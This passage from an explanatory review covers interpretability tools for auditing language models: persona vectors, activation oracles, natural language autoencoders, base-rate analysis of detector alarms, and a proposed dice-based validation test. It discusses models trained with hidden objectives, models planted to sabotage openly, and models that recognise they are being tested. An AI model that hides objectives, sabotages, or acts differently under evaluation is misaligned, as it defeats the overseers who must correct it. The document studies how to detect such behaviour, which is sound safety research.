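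*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested such vectors with system prompts, the instructions that developers give a chatbot. A language model wrote prompts that expressed each trait to different degrees, and the researchers compared those degrees with the vectors' readings. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination. The method therefore did worse on sycophancy and hallucination, which an auditor would probably care about more than funniness. The prompts also spelled out the traits, so someone reading them might have done as well, whereas a monitor is most useful when the text doesn't reveal the trait.

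The meaning of a reading can also depend on the persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default Assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but the phishing reading becomes high when the model plays an evil persona. A direction that separates true claims from false ones also depends on the persona, so a lie detector based on it might miss a false statement that the current persona accepts as true. Auditors would therefore need to identify the persona before interpreting most other readings.

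### Decoders that answer in words

A persona vector measures one trait that somebody chose in advance. Decoders are more flexible, because they are language models that describe another model's hidden states in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models under study. To ask about a hidden state v, they put a placeholder token in the question and change the oracle's own hidden state h at that position to

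h + |h| × v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The addition has the same length as h, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers. Training on about a million examples teaches it to answer questions about the text or instructions behind a hidden state.

The researchers tested one oracle on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracles had to state facts such as a person's favourite food from hidden states produced by the name alone. They were right about 14% of the time for models with public weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These results are impressive in that the correct answers were nowhere in the text, but most of the oracles' answers were wrong.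 The oracles also seldom expressed doubt, because they weren't trained to.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that the oracles gave made-up details with high confidence when questioned further. In many apparent successes, the oracle had reconstructed the nearby text from the hidden states and answered from that text. Such an answer, like the output of a probe that detects the word "sailor", is not evidence of what the model has inferred.

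Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these problems with better training data. They also found an easy way to filter out errors by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight responses agree. The filter raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept answers in only 19.4% of cases. It therefore discarded about three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. The filter also can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently.

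Yes-or-no questions need similar care. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "no". Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83, so the scores contained the information but the threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't require an auditor to ask questions. One copy of the model describes a hidden state in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave this tool to agents investigating the model with the hidden objective, but withheld the training data. Anthropic reports that these agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

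This is the best evidence so far that auditors can read an objective from hidden states without finding the data that caused it. However, the decoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained what that model had learned about the invented Oxford study. It might therefore mention reward models whatever hidden state it receives. Giving the same decoder hidden states from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a good control. The result also depended on the layer, since a decoder for a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the objective behind them.

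The same tool provides a rare example of an audit that benefited from reading a model's belief about its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the decoded text repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

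Decoded text can also indicate whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked a conversation as showing this belief if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary chats. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the percentage fell or stayed the same for all eleven. But turning an exam question into a chat message changes its format as well as its realism, so the decoder may partly be detecting the format, as Devbunova's first probe did. They recommend using the figures only for comparisons, since a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

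The decoded descriptions contain many false statements about the text, such as quotations that appear nowhere in it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. A description can also be false even if it allows an accurate reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a decoder for Qwen2.5-7B that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, reconstructions from its descriptions were nearly as accurate as those from an ordinary decoder's, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

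### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden objective, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 that have a hidden objective and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or 16%, would have a hidden objective.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and an alarm is 19 times as likely from a model with a hidden objective (0.95 against 0.05), so the posterior odds are 19 to 99. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

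| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The detector catches every bad case | 17% |
| It flags 1% of good cases instead of 5% | 49% |
| It flags 0.1% of good cases | 91% |
| 10% of cases are bad | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 cases is bad | 0.2% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few bad cases, which makes little difference. The bottom row is relevant to monitoring because a company that scans millions of conversations is looking for something much rarer than one in a hundred. A negative result is more informative here, because it lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 1% to about 0.05%.

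An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 78% when both fire, if their errors are independent. But two readouts of the same hidden states probably make many of the same mistakes, so a search of the training data, like the one that explained the Russian replies, is a better second test.

Unfortunately, auditing experiments have measured false alarms less than anything else. All 56 models in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues have a planted behaviour, so it can't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly, and flagged neither of two benign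 ones. That is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but a method that wrongly flags half of benign models would still clear both one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, auditors would need to test about 300 harmless models without a false alarm.

### Testing a readout where the answer is known

The clearest use of toy models in auditing is to score a readout on known latent parameters before anyone relies on it for unknown ones. Nobody has 300 frontier models known to be harmless, but small networks like the ones Yan and colleagues used train in an hour or less.

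The three dice would make a good start. A probe can work on the small network directly. A decoder that answers in words needs a language model, so researchers would first have to fine-tune one on sequences of rolls. A test could then go as follows:

1. **Prepare the contexts.** Include long ones that settle which die is in use, short ones that leave it open, and some that involve no dice at all. Calculate the exact posterior for each.
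2. **Check the model.** Its predictions of the next roll should match the posterior. If they don't, nobody can tell whether a wrong reading is the fault of the readout or of the model.
3. **Fix the procedure.** Choose the layer, the wording of the questions and the threshold for an alarm before looking at any test results.
4. **Score the probabilities.** Suppose the posterior is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A readout that reports the first die with certainty names the most probable die, but its squared errors add up to 0.089. A readout of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 scores 0.010, about nine times better.
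5. **Change the hidden state and keep the text.** Overwrite the mixture of dice, as Yan and colleagues did. A readout of the model's estimate should follow the change, while one that reconstructs the text will repeat its old answer.
6. **Add a die that was absent from training.** The readout should indicate that none of the three fits, instead of naming the nearest one.
7. **Move towards the real task.** Repeat the test with role-played users, assigned personas and planted objectives, each time with many harmless cases, and report misses and false alarms separately.

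Existing tests cover parts of this list. The secret-word models, for example, have a known answer, but responses are scored only as right or wrong, so the score can't show whether the oracle's uncertainty was justified. The dice can show this, because a readout can be compared with the posterior. If a readout reports certainty when the posterior is evenly split, it will probably be overconfident about users too, and no test on real users would expose the error as clearly.

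A decoder that passes the test with dice may still fail with people. One trained mostly on conversations might also do badly on dice simply because they are unfamiliar, so the later steps, with users and then planted objectives, matter too. An auditor has some grounds for expecting a similar error rate on a real model if the rate stays steady across all three steps, but should expect a higher one if it jumps at each step.

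### Planted goals and private users

Results with planted objectives may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training. Their results support this concern. Average success across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. If the training method matters that much, nobody can predict how often these tools would find a goal that developed naturally.

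Natural goals could also be easier to find than planted ones, because they may come without any training to conceal them. Auditors can trace a problem that nobody planted, as they did with the Russian replies, but we can't tell from one success how many problems they missed. For now, planted objectives are probably more useful for ruling tools out than for certifying them, because a tool that can't find a behaviour researchers trained in deliberately is unlikely to find one that arose by accident.

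An audit that reads a model's inferences about users might record someone's religion, health or politics when that person never mentioned them. The record could easily be wrong, since language models are often poor at guessing such things. Recording an inference also preserves it, possibly for years, whereas the model's hidden states normally disappear after the conversation.

Auditors can avoid much of this by working with invented users. To test whether a model gives worse advice to poor people, they can edit its belief about an invented user's income and compare the answers, without learning anything about a real person. Some tests still need real conversations, as the probes that failed on natural ones showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew their ordinary chats from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Auditors could also report only totals and delete the individual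 readings.

Readings of intent need the most caution, because a company might be tempted to use them to act against individuals. If one user in 10,000 means harm, and a detector catches 95% of such users but also flags 5% of everyone else, more than 99% of the people it flags will mean no harm.
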